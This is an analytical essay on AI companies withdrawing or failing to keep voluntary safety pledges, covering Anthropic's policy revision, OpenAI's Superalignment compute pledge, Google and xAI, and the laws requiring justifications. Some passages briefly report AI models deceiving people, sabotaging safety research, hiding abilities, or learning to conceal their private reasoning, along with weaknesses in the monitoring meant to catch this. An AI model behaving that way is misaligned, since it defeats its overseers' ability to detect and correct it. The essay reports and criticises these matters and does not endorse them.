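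Its staff have described the change differently. Thomas wrote that he felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy, even though he thought the new one was better. Kaplan said, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn". Thomas's reaction is closer to the compunction Ross had in mind, though Ross meant compunction about a person one has let down, and Thomas was grieving for an approach.

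### Pressure that was foreseeable

A father promises his daughter that he won't work at weekends, because he knows his boss will ask him to. When the boss does ask, the father can't use the request as his reason for going in, because he made the promise to help him resist such requests. If he maintains the generators at a hospital and the power fails one Saturday, he has a different sort of reason, and his daughter will probably understand.

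Competition gives a company both sorts of reason. Lost sales are like the boss's request, and the danger from a reckless rival is more like the power cut. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. Garrison Lovely, a journalist whom Zvi also quotes, thinks a company can never decide to stop racing if it believes the race is better with it taking part. If he is right, the competition argument would excuse dropping any safeguard that slowed the company down. Anthropic doesn't apply the argument so widely, since it has kept its ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do and has now accepted a six-week delay, and it hasn't yet lost its place in the race through either.

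Anthropic had considered careless rivals in 2023 and made an exception only for an extreme emergency, so it could hardly say that they took it by surprise. According to Bowman, the company was surprised instead by how little governments helped. That is a change of circumstances, but a company that binds itself in the hope of legislation should allow for the chance that the legislation won't come.

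But a danger isn't less serious because it was foreseeable. If the hospital's power fails every winter, the father should still go in, because the patients need him just as much. His daughter could fairly complain that he knew about the winter failures and shouldn't have promised her every weekend. He was at fault for making the promise, and showing that he was right to break it doesn't answer her complaint.

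Habryka can therefore think Anthropic was right to drop its policy and still want it held accountable. Another commentator noticed that critics of the change talked about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences, and Habryka replied that both were right. He thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the old policy. If it stopped for that reason, he says, it would look as though it had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

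If critics punish a company for openly withdrawing a bad pledge, the next company may keep its pledge on paper and ignore it. It therefore makes sense to direct most of the blame at the careless promise and anything the company gained from it, and to give the company credit for withdrawing openly. Blaming nobody would be worse, because companies could then benefit from impressive pledges and cancel them when they became burdensome.

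### Making a pledge conditional on rivals

Zvi thinks that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so from the start. Anthropic's 2024 policy did mention rivals, but he says it read as a provision for emergencies rather than as "we only hold back if everyone relevant signs on". A plainly conditional pledge would have misled fewer people. It would also have given rivals a reason to join, since they could get Anthropic to pause only by pausing too. When Anthropic pledges to pause regardless, rivals gain by carrying on.

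*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies such pledges with a mathematical model of a race between two teams. In each round, a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play slightly reduces the team's payoff and moves it forward at speed 1. Unsafe play doesn't reduce its payoff and moves it at a higher speed, *s*. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. An unsafe winner has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

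If the prize is large enough that the smaller costs and benefits don't matter, two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *p*. Both teams therefore do better playing safe when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a team that plays unsafe against a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe play prevails only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the value Han and colleagues mostly use, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. When *p* is between these thresholds, the teams would be better off if both played safe, but they tend to end up playing unsafe.

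Han and colleagues then let the teams commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both teams make it. If one of them cheats, the other can slow it down, at some cost to its own speed, or an outside institution can do so. Nobody punishes a team that openly refused to commit. The researchers calculated which strategies would prevail in a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is most successful:

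| Level of risk | Strategy that prevails with commitments and punishment by the other team |
|---|---|
| Low | Refuse to commit and play unsafe, which in the model is best for both teams |
| Lower part of the middle range | Commit, play safe and punish cheats, but play unsafe if the other team won't commit |
| Higher | Play safe without needing a commitment |

Punishing all unsafe play, whether or not the player had made a commitment, could suppress risk-taking that was worthwhile when the risk was low. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might be a better punishment.

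The model supports part of Anthropic's case, because the teams that do well in the middle range don't hold back alone. It also gives some support to Habryka's demand for accountability, because those teams make conditional commitments and punish those who break them. In the model's terms, Anthropic is somewhere between a cheat and an honest refuser, because it withdrew before a pause was due, but only after more than two years of being treated as committed.

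The model is less useful for judging how much risk is acceptable. In the model, the unsafe team loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, so "best for both teams" leaves out everyone who isn't racing. If the model included harm to bystanders, safe play would be the better outcome at much lower levels of risk.

A weakness of conditional pledges is that each company can wait for another to go first, or say that it can't tell whether the others have complied. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to check compliance. His November proposals would also require action by law instead of waiting for volunteers, and would give the government power to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic made a similar pledge on its own in 2023, but the law would also apply to its American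 rivals.

Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Without that agreement, a company under such a law could no longer cite American competition as a reason to weaken its safeguards, but it could still cite Chinese competition.

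## What an adequate justification must contain

A company can have a good reason for dropping a pledge and still justify the decision badly. Suppose a public swimming pool advertises two lifeguards at every session and then finds it can hire only one. The shortage is a good reason for the change. But if the manager says nothing until a parent notices, or puts up a sign about "operational efficiencies", the manager hasn't given parents the explanation they were due.

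The company needs stronger reasons if it had an obligation to keep its commitment, because the reasons must then outweigh that obligation. The other requirements depend on what people need the justification for. For example, the parents have to decide whether to send their children swimming, and they may want to argue with the manager while there is still time.

### What the people affected need

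Parents can keep their children at home only if they hear about the change before the session. Likewise, the company in the eight-week case should announce that it is ending its testing at three weeks, and do so long enough before release for a hospital to run its own tests. The company is also much less likely to listen to objections once customers are using the model. An emergency can shorten the notice. If attackers are already exploiting a hole in hospital software that the model could close, the company may have to release the model and explain the same day. Few product launches are like that, because the company usually picks the date.

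The company should give reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant to them. "We would have lost five weeks of sales" explains the decision to shareholders, but it gives Hansson's Ms. Smith, who bears some of the risk, no reason to accept that risk. The company should instead tell her that the model fixes a fault in her hospital's software, or that the last five weeks of tests would have repeated the first three. She may still disagree, but a justification doesn't have to satisfy everyone, or no company could ever justify a decision that affects billions of people. The reasons should at least be the real ones, though. If managers chose the date to spoil a rival's launch and found a safety argument afterwards, the argument may be sound, but Ms. Smith can't learn from it how they will decide next time.

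The public can't inspect an AI model, and the company that can has a stake in what the inspection finds, so an adequate justification must include evidence that someone outside the company can check. Companies reasonably object that disclosing some details would help attackers or competitors. An independent reviewer who sees everything and publishes a verdict can largely meet that objection, provided the reviewer is free to criticise the company and to say what it withheld.

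People who counted on the pledge also need to know how much more danger they face than if the company had kept it. At the pool, a rescue at the far end might take twenty seconds longer. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, the company will be tempted to report instead that its own adds almost no danger. That may be true, but people still wouldn't know what they lost when the testing stopped. Often nobody can quantify the difference, but the company can still list the tests it skipped and the faults they might have found.

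The requirement to provide substitute measures is the most debatable. Someone who stops driving a colleague to work doesn't have to find the colleague another lift. A safety pledge is different because the danger remains when the safety measure goes. A pool that loses a lifeguard can close the deep end, and a company that hasn't finished its promised testing can restrict access to the model until it has. If the company doesn't even look for a less burdensome protection, it is hard to believe that it took the pledge seriously. The substitute also has to address the same danger, so renovating the pool's changing rooms would not make up for losing the lifeguard.

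### Comply or explain

Companies listed in the UK have worked under a rule of this kind since the 1990s. The UK Corporate Governance Code contains provisions such as a nine-year limit on how long someone should chair a board. A company may depart from a provision, but it must explain why, and the lawyer Mike Flockhart points out that the UK Listing Rules require it to disclose the departure.

In the UK system, the duty to explain comes from the rules for listed companies, not from anything the company announced. So although the system looks like a model for the view that a pledge calls only for justification, it doesn't show that a safety pledge creates a duty to explain.

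The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, has set out what a good explanation contains. According to *FRC publishes guidance on improving the quality of comply or explain reporting*, a summary by the consultancy Black Sun Global, the company should name the provision, give the background, make a convincing case for what it does instead, and consider the risks and how it will reduce them. It should also write clearly and say whether and when it intends to comply. That last point is a useful addition to the list. If the company in the eight-week case stopped early because its testers fell ill, it can say that the next model will get the full eight weeks. If it can't say when it will return to eight weeks, it has in effect withdrawn the pledge and ought to admit it.

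The evidence on how well companies explain themselves is mixed. The FRC (2025) reviewed 100 listed companies and found that those reporting departures from its code increasingly gave clear explanations specific to their circumstances. Four months later, the FRC (2026) warned that companies, investors and advisers had come to regard any departure with suspicion. As a result, some companies declared full compliance even where another arrangement would have served shareholders better, and wrote boilerplate that revealed little about their governance. This is compatible with the 2025 finding, which covers only companies that reported a departure. The FRC also has some interest in reporting that its flexible code works.

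A shareholder who finds a company's explanation weak can vote against the directors or sell the shares. A member of the public can do neither, so an AI company must also explain itself to a more demanding audience.

### Legitimate expectations

Courts can provide that audience when a public body breaks a commitment. In English law, a person who has received a clear assurance from a public body may have a "legitimate expectation" that the body will keep it. Sometimes this entitles the person only to a hearing before the body changes its mind. In stronger cases, a judge decides whether the body's reasons for breaking the assurance are good enough.

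In 1993, a health authority moved Pamela Coughlan and a small group of other severely disabled patients to a new home, Mardon House, and promised that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home, which had become very expensive to run. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that the authority had shown no public interest strong enough to justify breaking its promise. The court gave weight to how few people had received the promise, how much it mattered to them, and the likelihood that keeping it would cost the authority only money.

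In *Paponette v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* (2010), minibus taxi owners had moved to a new terminus after the government assured them that a competing bus company would not control it. The government later put that company in charge. The Privy Council held that once the owners had proved the assurance, the government had to justify breaking it. The government had given the court no evidence of its reasons, and the judges declined to guess at them.

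The doctrine of legitimate expectation doesn't bind AI companies, which are not public bodies, and it might not help critics of Anthropic even if it did. Judges require an assurance that is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and the clause that let Anthropic's board revise the policy looks like a relevant qualification. Judges also give public bodies more freedom to change a general policy than to break a promise made to a few people. The doctrine's rule on the burden of proof is easier to apply to AI companies. Under *Paponette*, critics of Anthropic would first have to show who had been promised what, which Karnofsky also asked them. But once they can point to a published sentence beginning "we commit", the company must show why it was right to abandon that commitment.

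### SB 53, RAISE and the EU code

California has turned part of this into law for AI developers. Under its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). The company still chooses most of what it pledges, but the law requires it to keep each pledge for as long as the pledge remains in its framework.

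The company can also change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". It can therefore change its rules first and explain a month later, so the law does not guarantee the notice that a hospital would need. The law also does not specify what a justification must contain, so a single paragraph about competition might be enough.

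The law is more precise about secrecy. A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

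New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the amended California model, including its requirement to publish a justification for material changes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to record how and why they changed their frameworks, and to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. When they release a model, they must also tell the office why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Stating such conditions is a good requirement for any justification that depends on present circumstances, because readers can then tell when it no longer applies.

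| Rule | When the reasons are due | Who can judge them |
|---|---|---|
| UK governance code | In the annual report, often after the departure | Shareholders |
| Legitimate expectations | Before the change, if the person is entitled to a hearing | A court |
| SB 53 | Within 30 days of a material change | The public, though the state can penalise a failure to publish |
| RAISE Act | Within 30 days of a material change | The public, with state enforcement |
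| EU Code of Practice | Within five business days of confirming the change | The AI Office |

A company may be able to choose which of its documents these laws cover. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained in October that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP that had no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended both this document and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could weaken its RSP without owing California a justification. Anthropic did publish its reasons for version 3.0, but the legal duty offers little protection if a company can avoid it by writing a second document.

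### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying safety report that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it activated the associated safeguards anyway.

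OpenAI's framework also called for protection against a High model going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant.

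Calvin read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI denied that it had departed from its framework, so it offered no justification for doing so. If it read the framework's wording correctly, it owed none. But its evidence was weaker than its conclusion, because it relied on proxy tests and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had responded to the same kind of uncertainty about cybersecurity by assuming the worst. A good justification would have explained why it didn't do the same for autonomy.

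OpenAI could also have amended the framework before the launch and published a paragraph explaining why. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed. The FRC's warning seems relevant, because companies that expect trouble for admitting a departure will prefer to argue that there wasn't one. The public then gets a dispute about the words "in conjunction with" instead of an account of the risk.

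California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, and no penalty or official finding over the release appears to have followed. The state has since acted against OpenAI over other events. In September, it served the company with a subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, including the July attack on Hugging Face (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

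The state brought that case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models securely. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state proves them, they will show why someone who can demand the documents needs to check a company's account of its safety practices. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked for the law to go further after the Hugging Face attack.

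### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic offered its Risk Reports partly in place of the pause pledge. They couldn't make up for the lack of advance notice, but they can still show whether it was safe to continue without the pledge.

The first report argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May 2026 and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion, even though Anthropic had given METR additional nonpublic material.

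Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was more candid. It is 186 pages long, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological requests, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than in the first report, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

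A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left much of this out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other admissions, including one case where unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources. It also discusses training that rewarded or penalised what models wrote in their private reasoning, which can teach them to hide what they are doing. Ms. Smith will not read 186 pages, but specialists can read them and complain on her behalf.

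METR was the most important of those readers. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the case that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

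A justification for dropping a pause pledge has a serious weakness if it relies on models still being too weak to be dangerous. The pledge was for the time when models became dangerous and safeguards had not kept up. The argument gives people a reason to accept the present risk, but that reason gets worse with every more capable model. Under the EU code's test, Anthropic would have to name the point at which the argument no longer holds.

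The review also shows why the public version of a report may not be enough. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weak position. The reviewers also worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

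Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In October it gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy and now works inside the company, so it is not a complete outsider, though its unflattering findings suggest that it is still willing to criticize Anthropic.

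For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason, particularly from a company that worries about a race. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe those that mattered to METR's conclusions. SB 53 requires roughly the same disclosure when a company redacts its own documents. The public could therefore read an independent reviewer's conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning behind them.

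One omission from the public version of the August report is harder to defend. That version put the speed-up from AI in Anthropic's own research at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

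The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its doubt. The number mattered because, only five weeks earlier, Anthropic had set its threshold for automated research at about double the previous pace of progress. Readers who wanted to know whether Anthropic had reached that threshold got a firmer answer than the company had given itself. Trade secrecy doesn't explain leaving out "it seems plausible", because no rival could have gained much from it.

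The reports are weaker as a statement of added risk. Someone who had counted on the pause pledge would want to know how much more dangerous Anthropic's present course is than the one it pledged to follow, and a rating of "low" doesn't show this. Anthropic might reply that nobody can estimate the difference because the old policy never forced a pause. It could still describe what the old policy would have required for its current models and which of those measures it has not taken.

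A Risk Report is only as good a substitute for a pause as what its readers can do about the danger. A pause keeps a dangerous model from being built or released, while people only learn of the danger from a report, however frank it is. A report may be a better substitute if it goes to someone who can stop the model. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions to go ahead, but METR can only publish its opinion.

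## How the views judge other dropped or unmet pledges

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in public, before any pause was due. Other companies have failed in less orderly ways. OpenAI reportedly did not fulfill a pledge it had never withdrawn, Google and xAI were late with theirs, and OpenAI later changed its safety framework to allow an exception when rivals are careless.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

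In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It announced that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. Compute is the computing power that AI researchers need for their research.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn the pledge, explained the shortfall or published any figures.

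The pledge was less precise than it looked. "Secured to date" tied the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the total grew. OpenAI also spread the amount over four years without saying how much the team would get each year. A defender could say that the company has until July 2027, and that alignment work by other groups counts. But if a man promises his sister a fifth of his savings over four years for her bakery, and she has to close it after ten months because hardly any of the money has come, he can't defend himself by saying he still has three years left.

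The promise view is strongest here. OpenAI named a figure and a purpose, and the researchers on the team knew about both. It published this budget while inviting researchers to apply, so the budget was close to being part of a job offer. That distinguishes it from the private budgets that companies routinely move between departments without wronging anyone.

The policy view does little to excuse OpenAI, because the company never announced a revision. Its pledge was probably the most generous of those discussed here, since nobody could have demanded a fifth of its computing power before it made the offer. But OpenAI is at fault even under the justification view, because it gave no reasons for falling short. The view that safety measures are owed without any pledge applies less to this case. A company mustn't build systems it can't control, but it doesn't follow that it must spend a particular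 share of its chips on research.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made commitments to the White House. In the wording that Wang and colleagues reproduce, for "all new significant model public releases" within the commitments' scope, the companies were to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses, and to include the safety evaluations they had conducted. At Seoul in 2024, Google also committed to "provide public transparency" about how it was carrying out its safety commitments, except for sensitive commercial information and details that would increase risk.

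On 25 March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to developers and paying subscribers, and a few days later to free users. It published no safety documentation until mid-April, when it issued a short model card, a summary of what a model can do and how the company tested it. It published a longer technical report at the end of the month. Tulsee Doshi, the product's manager, had told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

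Google's defence depends on what counts as a public release, much as OpenAI's answer to the SB 53 allegation depended on the words "in conjunction with". Members of the public could use the model from the first day, so it seems to have been a public release in the ordinary sense, whatever Google called it. Google has a better point about timing, because neither pledge set a deadline, though a pledge's purpose can imply one. For example, a café that promises to list allergens breaks that promise if it posts the list after customers have eaten.

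If Google had done the tests before release, as Doshi said, the delay made nobody less safe. People only had to take the company's word for three weeks. On the view that companies owe safety measures with or without a pledge, that is still a fault, because people exposed to a risk should be able to learn why a company thinks it acceptable. But it is a much smaller fault than not testing.

### xAI's missed deadlines

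The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an eight-page draft on the first day of the summit. The draft covered only models that xAI was not yet developing. The company said it would release an updated version within three months.

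xAI let that date pass in May without publishing a new version or an explanation. The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, pointed out the lapse. xAI published its framework in August, about six months after the summit. It had already released Grok 3 a week after the draft and Grok 4 in July.

xAI's draft framework did little to meet the Paris deadline, because it covered no model the company had or was building. xAI could argue that the draft was enough, since nobody at Seoul had ruled out drafts. The second deadline is a simpler case, because xAI chose the date itself and missed it without comment. On the policy view, xAI could easily have changed the date by saying so, so its silence is hard to excuse.

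On the view that safety measures are owed with or without a pledge, xAI's missed dates matter less than its release of the two models before it had finished deciding which risks would make it hold a model back. Publishing a framework doesn't ensure that a company will hold back a risky model either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety, one reviewer complains that xAI has no defined decision-making authority or oversight body, which leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

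Mistral and Zhipu, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai, signed the same commitments at Seoul as xAI. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a safety framework by June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. On the promise view, they broke the commitments more clearly than xAI did, because xAI eventually published something.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the release of models that scored above "medium". In April 2025 the company published a new version with simpler levels and an exception. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

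Under the clause's conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These terms are stricter, at least on paper, than those of Anthropic's October 2024 exception, though OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause.

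This case is the easiest for the policy view, because OpenAI had labelled the first framework a "beta" and announced the exception before relying on it. A defender of the promise view could still say that OpenAI had weakened an assurance, but would have to explain why anyone should have expected a beta to stay the same. The clause also resembles a pledge to do something or explain why not, which is what the justification view requires.

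Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the same revision also stopped requiring tests on fine-tuned versions of its models (those given further training for a special purpose), except in some cases. He complained that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. If he is right, OpenAI disclosed one loosening but not the other, and on the policy view only the undisclosed one gives people grounds for complaint.

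This notice doesn't help if a model is too dangerous to release. On the view that safety measures are owed anyway, OpenAI would still have to show that its own release was acceptable. The condition about overall risk partly addresses this, but a company might meet it by comparing its model with a reckless rival's, which would leave people exposed to two dangerous models.

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it also said it would rewrite its safety rules. Announcing a rewrite before finishing it gives people time to object, and Anthropic gave no such notice for version 3.0. On every view, a company may make its rules stricter without objection, since someone who promised three weeks of testing breaks no promise by providing eight. If a rewrite also drops or relaxes particular rules, the company owes an explanation for each one, even when the new rules are stricter overall.

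### What changes the verdicts

| View | OpenAI's computing power | Google's safety report | xAI's framework | OpenAI's clause on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | A wrong, unless something stronger outweighed it | A small breach | A breach, at least of the second deadline | A weaker assurance, though perhaps never a promise |
| Revisable policy | At fault for leaving the figure uncorrected | At fault if "experimental" releases count | At fault for letting the date pass in silence | No complaint |
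| Beyond duty | Owes reasons it never gave | Gave a reason, but a thin one | Owes reasons it never gave | Gave its reasons in advance |
| Misled reliance | May have wronged researchers who joined because of it | Little provable loss | Little provable loss | Little loss, because people had warning |
| Owed anyway | No duty to spend exactly a fifth | A minor fault if the tests were done | Wrong if it released risky models without a plan | The clause excuses nothing |

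Giving notice makes the most difference on the policy view. Suppose OpenAI had announced in early 2024 that customers were using more of its chips than expected and that the Superalignment team would get a twentieth instead of the pledged fifth. That would have left no grounds for complaint on the policy view and fewer on the reliance view, since a researcher deciding whether to join would have known the real figure. On the promise view, OpenAI would still have broken its promise, though it would have been more honest about it.

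Whether delivering late is nearly as bad as never delivering depends on what was promised. A researcher who gets the promised chips a year late can still use most of them. A safety report is mainly useful before people start relying on a model, so it can lose much of its value if it is three weeks late. xAI's framework appeared in August, when it could still guide later releases but was too late for Grok 3 and Grok 4. A company that expects to be late can say so and give a new date. If it misses one date after another, people may reasonably conclude that it has abandoned the pledge.

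A named recipient makes it easier to say whom a company has let down. Leike's team had a complaint about the missing chips that a reader of OpenAI's website did not. The governments that received the Seoul commitments could have given xAI another three months. But the people who could release a company from a commitment may not be the people it puts at risk. If the British and South Korean governments had excused every signatory from publishing anything, the main objection under the promise view would have disappeared, but someone harmed by an unsafe model would be no better off. The view that safety measures are owed with or without a commitment is the only one on which the recipient makes no difference.

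### The White House commitments, scored

Wang and colleagues looked at a much larger set of pledges, the eight commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered each one for 16 companies, using only material the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

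The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined that September averaged about 45. The gap was even wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry association, at about 74 per cent, and the other ten companies, at about 41. Both groups of signatories had over 15 months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the early signatories' higher scores. They suspect the commitments suited those companies' existing business better.

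| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because many of them got full marks for labelling sound and images when they made no models that produced any. The study's abstract gives the lowest score, for the security of model weights, as 17 per cent instead of 23. Changing Palantir's score from full marks to zero would account for the difference, and the paper lists Palantir with both scores.

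A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. On the promise view, a company that privately does what it pledged has kept its word. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check whether companies kept their pledges than that companies broke them.

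High scores can mislead too. The researchers gave credit for a step that fitted a commitment even if the company also undermined that commitment in another way. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI's first place doesn't reflect how it handled its pledge to the Superalignment team, which wasn't one of the White House commitments. Google earned the point for reporting its safety evaluations, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report less than three months later.

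### The Safety Index on pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in its Summer 2026 index. Using evidence gathered up to 3 June, seven outside experts assessed the companies under 37 headings in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced its pledge with conditions that depend on competitors, and OpenAI had its clause about rivals. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid. Another said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers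 feared that such conditions would lead to a race to the bottom.

The finding is good evidence of a pattern, but the four pledges were not equally firm. Under Google's 2024 framework, for example, the company would pause further development or deployment or take other steps if safeguards weren't ready in time, so even the original allowed it to continue. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the panel's reviewers share its concerns. This is some reason to discount the grades, but less reason to doubt that companies changed their documents, since anyone can compare the versions.

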